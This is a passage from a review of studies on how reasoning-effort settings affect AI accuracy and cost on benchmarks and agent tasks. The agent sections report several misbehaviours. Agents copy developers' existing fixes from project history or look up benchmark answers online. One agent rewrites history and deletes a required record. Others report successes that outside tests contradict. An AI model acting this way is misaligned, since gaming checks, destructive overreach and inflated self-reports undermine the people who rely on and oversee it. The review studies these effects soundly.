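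Each additional search brought a smaller gain as effort rose. Going from low to medium effort, gpt-oss-120b made about 7 more searches per question and gained 12.7 points, while going from medium to high added about 9 searches and 5.3 points. Changing the search tool sometimes improved accuracy with fewer searches than raising effort did. With BM25, an older tool that matches keywords, gpt-oss-120b needed high effort and 19 searches per question to reach 28.67%. With the better tool, it reached 24.94% at low effort with about 2 searches.

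The last column of the table gives the calibration error, which measures how far each model's stated confidence in its answers was from the share that were correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the error tends to fall as effort rises, but their figures show a clear fall only for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-120b, the error barely changed with the better search tool and rose from 43.59% to 46.48% with BM25. The larger model answered more questions correctly at high effort, but its stated confidence was no more reliable.

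### Where the gains level off

The highest effort settings can still matter a great deal on harder tasks. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can restate advanced mathematics in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers reran four models at lower settings than those used for the main results.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 201 of the 341 tasks (58.9%) at its main setting and 114 (33.4%) at medium. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 179 (52.5%) at its main setting and 136 (39.9%) at medium. Medium is the default for both models, so a developer who never changed the setting would get the lower scores.

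Claude Opus 5 lost little accuracy and Claude Fable 5 almost none, but the researchers lowered the effort setting for these two models only to high. The Claude models may be less sensitive to effort, or the drop to high may have been a smaller reduction than the other models received.

*Exstill* (2026) reports DeepSeek's results for V4.1-Flash, in which accuracy rose more steadily with token use. Raising the effort value from 25 to 100 lifted the model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The lowest effort level in DeepSeek's own API is 50, so customers there have less to gain.

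Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well at the medium reasoning setting as at high in *ArgGYM* (2026), a set of software-checked tasks about arguments whose conclusions hold only until a stronger counterargument defeats them. Most of the model's scores rose from low to medium, but from medium to high as many fell as rose.

### Scoring students' explanations

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, studied a scoring task that requires judgement as well as reasoning. An AI assistant from Khan Academy, an online learning organisation, asks students to explain their answers to mathematics questions, and a scorer decides whether each student has met each of two or three criteria. Frohn used 900 of these conversations, with 2,100 yes-or-no decisions in total, and treated the majority view of three trained people as the correct score.

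He measured agreement with **Cohen's kappa** (κ), which allows for the fact that two scorers would sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the model and the human raters each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of decisions by chance. If they agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

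The table gives κ for each model and level. The average number of reasoning tokens, from a sample of 20 conversations, is in brackets.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 (0) | 0.700 (70) | 0.743 (119) | 0.742 (181) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 (0) | 0.705 (40) | 0.752 (108) | 0.763 (194) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 (0) | 0.760 (42) | 0.759 (96) | 0.763 (188) |
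| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 (0) | 0.710 (0) | 0.782 (716) | 0.771 (417) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not available | 0.794 (100) | 0.788 (120) | 0.793 (124) |

GPT-5.4 got nearly all its improvement from about 42 tokens of reasoning, roughly 30 words. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the rise from 0.701 to 0.760 would mean about three more correct decisions in every hundred. Quadrupling the reasoning after that added almost nothing.

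Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were flat between the low and high settings, but its reasoning grew only from 100 tokens to 124, so the experiment barely tested whether more reasoning would help.

Gemini 3 Flash didn't reason at all at low effort in the sample, and it reasoned more at medium than at high. Frohn found the same pattern when he repeated the sampling. The model's κ tracked the number of reasoning tokens rather than the effort setting. It stayed flat from minimal to low, jumped at medium and fell slightly at high.

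Some of the models may also be near the best score this task allows, because the human raters did not always agree with each other. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three or more raters, ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 depending on the criterion. The two measures aren't identical, but a model with a κ of 0.79 is already in that range, and longer reasoning can't settle a case on which trained people disagree.

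GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, which a ceiling doesn't explain. Frohn mentions that reasoning models can read too much into a student's words. That could explain the drop, but not the recovery at medium effort, where the models reasoned for even longer. Across all the models, κ tended to rise with effort, but no step from one level to the next was statistically significant after Frohn corrected for multiple comparisons.

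### Voting instead of raising effort

Frohn also tested voting over repeated runs, the method OpenAI had used to raise o1's mathematics score. He compared one, three, five and seven runs on the four models that could run with little or no reasoning.

Voting produced no significant gain. Voting across seven runs raised GPT-5.4's κ from 0.701 to 0.714, and no model gained more than 0.02. The models gave nearly the same scores in every run, so voting left most of their mistakes uncorrected, as it had with o1 on graduate-level science questions.

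For GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort was much better value than voting. A thousand decisions cost $3.22 without reasoning and $3.95 at low effort, for a gain of 0.059. Taking seven votes per decision without reasoning would cost about $22.54 for a gain of 0.013. Neither method helped Mini or Nano much, and low effort made them worse. Frohn did not try voting at higher effort levels because of the cost, so the two methods might still work well together.

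The experiment also shows how much the temperature setting can distort a comparison of effort levels. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano had a κ of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. At medium effort, its κ was 0.743. Comparing that with 0.564 could suggest that reasoning improved the result, although medium effort was slightly worse than no reasoning at equal temperatures.

### Estimates and unanswered questions

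In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), models estimated 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers had calculated the correct values from raw survey data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. Each answer had to include an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

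The next table shows the median error, as a percentage of the true value, for four of the nine reasoning models. The share of questions without a valid answer is in brackets.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% (16.8%) | 39.0% (12.0%) | 37.3% (13.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% (1.8%) | 22.9% (1.5%) | 22.9% (1.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9% (21.5%) | Not available | 20.9% (0%) |
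| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9% (88.8%) | 25.7% (14.5%) | 24.2% (0%) |

DeepSeek-Reasoner answered all 400 questions at high effort but only about 45 at low effort. The model had no effort setting, so the researchers set "low" as a thinking budget of 2,000 tokens, and the model usually used it all and returned nothing. Its measured error at low effort was a quarter of its error at high effort, but the few questions it finished were probably easier. Counting every missing answer as a failure would make the model appear more accurate at high effort.

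The same problem affects Gemini 3 Pro, which left more than a fifth of the questions unanswered at low effort and none at high effort. A fair comparison would use only the questions that a model answered at both levels.

Hobor and colleagues' own figures don't support their suggestion that missing answers also explain why Gemini 3 Flash did better at low effort on a combined measure of accuracy and uncertainty. The model left 2% of questions unanswered at low effort and 10% at medium, so its low-effort score covers more of the questions.

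The researchers found no significant trend in accuracy with effort when they pooled all nine models. The pooled average hides GPT-5.2's large improvement between low and medium effort, and it includes the misleading low-effort scores of DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro. The finding is better read as reflecting differences between models than as proof that effort has no effect on estimates.

A lack of knowledge is a plausible reason for Claude Opus 4.5's flat results, since more reasoning can't recover a survey figure that the model never learned. The models gave wider ranges at higher effort but remained overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level, and effort made no significant difference overall.

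### Gemini's fall on CaveBench

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out from pictures of the inside of an apparatus what someone did to it from outside. In one scene, a pendulum, a balloon and a ball move inside a closed vehicle, and the model must infer when the vehicle accelerated, braked or turned. The effort experiment used 200 simulated episodes with six steps each. An answer counted as correct only if the model identified every action at all six steps.

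| Model | Effort | Correct answers | Average output tokens | Output cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 59.5% | 520 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 67.0% | 1,266 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 74.0% | 3,330 | 8,192 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 15.5% | 1,841 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 21.5% | 5,345 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 8.0% | 5,870 | 6,144 |

Sol improved with each increase in effort, while Gemini improved at medium effort and then lost more than half its correct answers at high effort. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well each model uses the extra reasoning.

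The token counts suggest a simpler explanation, that Gemini ran out of tokens. Its average response at high effort was 274 tokens short of the cap. Since no response could exceed the cap, at least 72% came within 1,000 tokens of it. Many probably hit the cap before Gemini had finished its answer. Sol's average response used less than half of its allowance.

When a response contained no usable answer, Lin and colleagues sent one follow-up request at low effort, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. This raised Gemini's high-effort score only from 6.0% to 8.0%. But Gemini's ordinary low-effort responses averaged 1,841 tokens, so the cap may have cut off some of the follow-ups too.

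This does not prove that Gemini would have kept improving with a larger cap. Rerunning the high-effort test with a much larger one would show whether it does. Until then, the fall from 21.5% to 8.0% is only weak evidence that extra reasoning harmed the model's judgement.

### Differences that may be chance

Sol's accuracy improved overall at higher effort but declined on some of the 20 pieces of apparatus. It rose from 40% at low effort to 100% at high effort on a scene with swinging pendulums, but fell from 70% to 50% on one where a load changes the colours in a transparent material. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model at higher effort may notice more details in an image and misinterpret some of them.

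That may be true, but each scene had only ten questions, so the score fell from seven correct answers to five. With 20 scenes, a drop of that size in at least one of them would be unsurprising even if effort did no harm. The pendulum scene's rise from four correct answers to ten is harder to explain by chance.

Repeating a test at one effort setting shows how much a score varies when effort stays the same. Sol at medium effort solved 68.0% of 200 questions in CaveBench's main comparison and 67.0% of the same questions in the effort experiment. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) made this kind of check deliberately in its main comparison, running Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with no effort setting. High is the default, so both sets of runs should have used the same effort. The paper warns against taking the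 result as evidence that high effort has no benefit, since the comparison included no lower level.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*) looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. Standard arithmetic tests did not show the effect, so the researchers built their own tests.

In their simplest task, the researchers tell the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers asked for more reasoning. It fell to about 80% when they used irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the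 probability version and improved with more reasoning on the code version.

In another task, models predicted the grades of 500 real students from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. The models had been relying on plausible assumptions about what affects grades, and the examples let them check those assumptions against data.

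Familiar wording could also mislead the models. In one question, researchers told them that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 recognised the famous birthday paradox, and their accuracy fell as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant material, apparently because this made the puzzle harder to recognise.

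These tasks leave little room for reasoning to improve accuracy. If a model already answers nearly every counting question correctly right away, longer reasoning can raise its score only slightly, but can also lower it. The results show that reasoning can lower accuracy on easy questions with misleading details, but not how often ordinary questions are like that.

### Whether length causes the errors

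Gema and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In one, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using thinking budgets and phrases such as "think harder" for Claude and the low, medium and high effort settings for OpenAI's models. In the other, they gave no instruction about length, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

The second method produced larger effects. On the counting task with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest. But as in Muennighoff and colleagues' similar test, mistakes may have caused the extra length. If so, stopping the model earlier would not produce the right answer.

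The two methods gave different results on a set of 200 logic puzzles, in which the model must work out from a list of clues who lives where or does which job. When the researchers didn't ask Opus 4 for a particular amount of reasoning, its longer responses were consistently less accurate. When they asked it for more reasoning, its accuracy rose, fell, and then recovered. This suggests that on these puzzles, long responses were often a sign that the model was struggling rather than the cause of its errors.

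The counting task gives better evidence of a causal effect, because Opus 4 did worse there even when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. The reasoning text also shows models moving away from correct answers. In some cases it went from irrelevant numbers to the simple answer and back again. The longest responses to the logic puzzles repeatedly cast doubt on sound deductions. These are only examples, so they don't show how many errors arose this way. A more direct test would interrupt one response at several points, as budget forcing can, and check whether a correct answer later became wrong.

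*Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds evidence that irrelevant material affects whether longer responses are less accurate. It also collected five responses per question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading documents added, they were less accurate on all four. But the distractors also made the models write more, so this experiment has the same difficulty separating cause from symptom.

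### Newer models

The newest models Gema and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025, so their results don't show whether models on sale in late 2026 are still as easily distracted.

Some newer models have done worse at higher effort settings, but distraction may not be the cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash probably hit its output cap on CaveBench. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano scored students less accurately at low effort than with no reasoning, but recovered at medium effort, whereas the distraction effect should grow as the reasoning gets longer. Neither experiment tested whether adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy more at higher effort.

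The original test cannot be repeated unchanged on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, because neither model offers the thinking budgets or the off switch that the researchers used with Opus 4. A researcher would have to compare effort levels instead, and use the reported token counts to check that higher effort produced longer reasoning.

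## Accuracy and cost in agents: a test of eight models

An agent is a language model in a program that lets it act repeatedly, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results, until it signals that the task is finished. The effort setting can affect the outcome in more ways here than on a single question, because it applies to every step and can change how many steps the model takes and what it does in them.

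Sun and colleagues tested eight models in October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and test, they kept the tasks, prompts and agent program fixed and changed only the effort level.

| Test | Tasks | Runs per task at each level |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 10 |
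| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 jobs done by typing commands | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 44 changes to existing software | 1 |

Only Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro involve agents. The study cost about $14,000, so Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level. They also left out max effort on the four OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price, so the top level for those models is xhigh.

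Five of the six researchers list Together AI as an affiliation, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. Together AI sells access to open-weight models, including the four in the study, and so competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers' call for vendors to make their reasoning charges verifiable is in line with the company's commercial interests. But their results don't obviously favour its products, since the cost-saving method they recommend worked worst on some of the models it sells.

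### Average scores

These are the scores at the lowest level with reasoning and at the highest level tested. For GLM-5.2, those levels are high and max, because its only setting below high is off.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 57.3% → 75.3% |
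| GLM-5.2 | 86.3% → 90.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% → 95.3% | 56.2% → 69.7% |

Higher effort usually raised scores. In mathematics it raised every model's score except DeepSeek's, which was already near the maximum. On Terminal-Bench it raised the scores of six of the eight models. Kimi K3's drop there amounts to four of the 89 tasks and could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval around each Terminal-Bench score extends about 8 to 10 points either way.

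Models sometimes scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79.7% of the AIME problems with reasoning off and 72.3% at low effort. Inkling also got its best Terminal-Bench score, 42.7%, with reasoning off. This is possibly because a model without hidden reasoning writes its working in the visible reply instead, as Google Cloud warns that Gemini may do.

### Solved sets and reversals

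An average can rise while individual tasks go from solved to failed. To find such tasks, Sun and colleagues compared **solved sets**, the lists of tasks that a model solved at each effort level. If higher effort only added solutions, every task solved at a lower level would also be solved at a higher one. A task solved at the lower level but failed at the higher one is a reversal, and the change in the total is the number of newly solved tasks minus the number of reversals.

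When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting was raised from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models had at least one reversal on Terminal-Bench between their lowest and highest effort levels.

A reversal in a single pair of runs does not show that higher effort made the task harder for the model. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p₁ at the lower level and p₂ at the higher one, and that the runs are independent. Then:

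chance of a reversal = p₁ × (1 − p₂)

If both probabilities are 80%, the chance of a reversal is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, even though effort has no effect. The chance of a gain is also 16%, so 89 such tasks would produce about 14 reversals and 14 gains on average. Real tasks vary, and those that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails seldom reverse.

Sol's figures are consistent with xhigh having no effect. If 61 tasks always succeeded, two always failed and 26 had a 50% chance of success on each run, Sol would solve an average of 74 tasks at each level, with 6.5 gains and 6.5 reversals. It actually had five gains and eight reversals. If each of those 13 changed tasks was equally likely to be a gain or a reversal, a split at least that uneven would happen about 58% of the time. Every model has some tasks that it solves only sometimes, so at least one reversal in each of the eight models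 would be expected from chance alone.

Two scoring rules may also have caused runs at higher effort levels to fail some tasks. Terminal-Bench stops each run at a time limit, which slow, high-effort runs are more likely to reach. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues applied the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 fails even if its solution passes the tests. A developer with no such limits might see fewer reversals.

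### The check with four runs

To test whether reversals persist across repeated runs, Sun and colleagues used published runs from another benchmark, DeepSWE, which includes five of their eight models. It has 113 long software-engineering tasks, each run four times per model at each effort level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a reversal required at least one success at the lower level and four failures at the higher.

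Every model still had at least one reversal between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 90 to 85. Sol gained two and lost three. GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost eight between high and max.

The stricter rule nearly eliminates chance reversals on tasks that a model usually solves. If the model has an 80% chance of success per run at both effort levels, a reversal happens about once in 600 tasks. But chance reversals remain common on tasks that a model seldom solves, as in the earlier example of Inkling, so a benchmark with many hard tasks will still produce many of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. They describe these as observed reversals and do not claim that higher effort lowered the chance of success on those tasks.

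A single run at xhigh may still fail a task that high would have solved. But if chance is the cause, it makes sense to try again, and there is no particular reason to lower the effort.

Other work has stronger evidence that higher effort can worsen an agent's results in particular situations. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* paired runs at the default setting with runs at high effort on tasks involving a conflict. The model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs and only at the default in 37, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did much worse at high effort on tasks that test initiative. On 28 tasks that it could solve alone at both settings, it passed 52% of the test runs at the default and 27% at high effort. The other five models' overall scores rose by 2.7 to 5.7 points at high effort.

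### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their summary states that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which at first appears to contradict the gains in the studies above. They ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, with 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000.

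Only part of the project compared effort levels. The researchers made 36 comparisons, each between two settings of one model in the same agent program on the same benchmark. The higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Because ties count towards the 21, the detailed results support a weaker claim than the one in the summary. Even if none of the 21 were ties, a count of 21 or more would occur about one time in five if the higher setting were as likely to help as to hurt.

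The settings also differed less than the word "high" suggests. Twelve comparisons tested o4-mini at low and high effort. The other 24 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 without reasoning and with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of the starting point that Anthropic suggested for complex tasks. The Claude results therefore compare a modest amount of reasoning with none, on models from 2025.

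Across the 36 comparisons, the effect of more reasoning depended heavily on the task. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website lists o4-mini at 53.1% at low effort and 64.8% at high effort, which cost about three times as much. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and each run cost around $1,600. The website's maintainers have stopped adding models, so its results can't show whether the pattern holds for models on sale in late 2026.

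A small test on newer agents has the same limits. *Reveree* (2026) measured how well agents work out what a compiled program does, and reports that Claude Opus's score declined steadily as effort rose, from 0.517 at low to 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may be a single challenge. On the same kind of task, OpenAI's Codex agent improved from 0.241 to 0.345 at its highest setting.

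### The price of effort on easy tasks

The evidence on cost is clearer than the evidence on reversals. Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so higher effort could not have turned a failure into a success. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Most increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On DeepSWE, the same change multiplied it by 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.

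Sol's costs on SWE-Bench Pro show where the money goes. The average task cost 27 cents at low and $1.24 at xhigh. Longer reasoning accounts for part of this, but charges for input alone rose from 17 cents to 60 cents, because Sol made 28.4 calls to the model per task instead of 14.7. Each call sends the whole history of the task again. If every step adds the same amount of text, n calls process an amount proportional to:

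1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

By this formula, nearly doubling the number of calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, multiplies the input by about 3.6. Input charges actually rose by a factor of 3.5.

Small differences in average cost are less reliable, because a few expensive runs can shift an average. *The Price of Thinking* compared Claude Sonnet 5's high setting with its default, which is equivalent. Setting it explicitly cost 15% more per call on average, though the median cost was almost identical. Most of the gaps that Sun and colleagues found between levels are far larger than 15%.

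A user usually learns which tasks were easy only after running them, so overspending on those tasks also doesn't prove that the user should have chosen low effort. Whether xhigh is worth paying for on every task depends on how many of the harder tasks need it.

### When switching reasoning off costs more

On agent tasks, the setting with no reasoning tokens can be the most expensive. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Compared with low effort, turning reasoning off raised input charges from 0.21 to 2.58 cents per task, far more than it saved on reasoning tokens, and made the total cost 4.6 times as high.

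Sun and colleagues explain that the agent compensates for the missing reasoning by taking more steps. A model that can plan before acting might combine several commands into one. Without a plan, it may try a command, look at the result and try another, and each step adds the cost of processing the growing history.

For a similar reason, low effort doesn't always save tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) ran agents through sequences of five tasks and counted the tokens used per solved task. Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count hardly changed with the effort level, but the share of sequences it completed rose from 55% at low to 100% at high.

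### Copying the existing fix

Raising effort also changed how agents worked. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects whose developers have already fixed the problem. In the benchmark's original version, the agent receives a copy of the project with its full history. That history can include the developers' fix, which the agent can find and copy.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the developers' fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. One task was to repair a check on data entering a library catalogue. With reasoning off, Sol wrote a working fix from the problem description in 15 calls, at a cost of $0.19. At xhigh, it did much the same work, then searched the project's history, found the developers' fix, replaced its own file with theirs and confirmed that the two matched exactly. Both runs passed, but the one at xhigh took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

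Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. At xhigh effort, Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions stopped it. The table compares how much each model gained in the two versions when effort was raised from its lowest level with reasoning to its highest.

| Model | Original version | Without access to the fixes |
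|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

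All eight models scored 11 to 30 percentage points lower at their top effort level once they could no longer access the fixes. The drop was statistically significant for five of the models individually. The average apparent gain from raising effort shrank by roughly two-thirds, from about 26 points to 8, and Sol's gain disappeared completely.

Some of that may have another cause, because blocking the internet also keeps an agent from reading documentation, which is a legitimate way to solve a programming problem. The figures for a single model are also rough, since there are only 44 tasks with one run each, and one task is worth 2.3 points. But the original version clearly overstates how much higher effort would help a developer with a new bug, because nobody has written the fix yet.

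Kapoor and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut on other benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to answer a question by searching the web found the benchmark's answers online.

### More checking

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs by type, including planning a check, running one and confirming a result. On the version of SWE-Bench Pro without the fixes, all eight models checked more at their highest level than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's own runs averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lower level and 12.3 at the higher on tasks it solved at both. On tasks it failed at both, the averages were 4.3 and 5.5.

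This shows that extra checking is often unnecessary or ineffective, but not that it is useless in general, because the comparison covers only tasks with the same result at both effort levels. It leaves out tasks that an agent failed at low effort and solved at high effort, where checking would have helped. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed in runs where they verified their results, depending on the benchmark. These figures may overstate the benefit of checking, because an agent that gets stuck early may never have anything to verify.

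Checks can fail because the agent tests for the wrong thing. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting a piece of DNA, Sol at its highest effort level reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test showed that it did not. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At max effort it did more checking, but it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required it to keep. At the lower level it left the record alone and passed.

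An agent's report of its own success is not a reliable substitute for an outside test, even at high effort. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents built statistical models and reported how good they were. On one measure, the agents claimed better results than the researchers' evaluation found in 83% of Claude Code runs and about half of Codex runs, and there was no sign of improvement as effort rose.

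### Laddering

If low effort is enough for many tasks and high effort for some of the rest, a developer can try low effort first. In **laddering**, the agent runs once at the lowest effort level that includes reasoning, and an outside check tests the result. If the result fails, the agent starts again from scratch at the highest level, and the developer pays for both runs.

Sun and colleagues reconstructed laddering from their existing runs rather than running it live, and reported that it matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model on every benchmark. This reconstruction guarantees that result, because it counts a task as solved if the model solved it at either the lowest or the highest level.

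The cost was not guaranteed to fall. A simple formula shows when it does. Let L be the average cost of a low-effort run, H the average cost of a high-effort run, and f the share of tasks that fail at low effort. If failed tasks cost about the same to retry as other tasks cost to run, then:

average cost of laddering = L + f × H

Suppose a low-effort run costs 40 cents and a high-effort run costs $1. If a quarter of the low-effort runs fail, laddering costs 65 cents per task. If 65% fail, it costs $1.05, and using high effort from the start would have been cheaper.

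Laddering's median saving across models, compared with always using the highest effort level, was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro without the fixes. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks with laddering than at their highest level, but four cost more to run.

| Model | Change in cost | Change in cost, including the user's time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
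| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% for Sol, from 76.1% to 83.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 73.0% to 84.3% for Kimi K3. Inkling failed too often at low effort, solving less than a third of its tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash's low-effort runs were too expensive. Retries can add at most the full cost of the highest level, so its 88% cost increase means that its low-effort runs cost at least 88% as much as its runs at max, and starting low could save almost nothing.

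The last column adds the cost of waiting. Sun and colleagues value the user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and estimate the wait from the number of tokens and the model's speed. For Sol at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, about six minutes of waiting raised the cost of an average easy task from $1.24 to $4.62. This calculation assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. Someone who works on another task while the agent runs loses much less, so the middle column is a better guide for them.

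### How much comes from the second attempt

Laddering gives an agent a second chance at a task, which a single run at a fixed level does not. To separate the effect of the second chance from the effect of changing levels, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare laddering with retrying at the same level. Each entry gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The levels are low and xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where they are high and max.

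| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high (laddering) | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

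Two attempts at high effort solved the most tasks for all five models, so a developer who cares only about success is better off using high effort for both. Laddering is a way to save money. For Sol, it cut the cost by 37% but lowered the success rate by about three percentage points. The table is also evidence that higher effort improves the odds on hard programming tasks, since a high-effort retry solved many more of the failed tasks than a second low-effort run did.

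### The need for a reliable check

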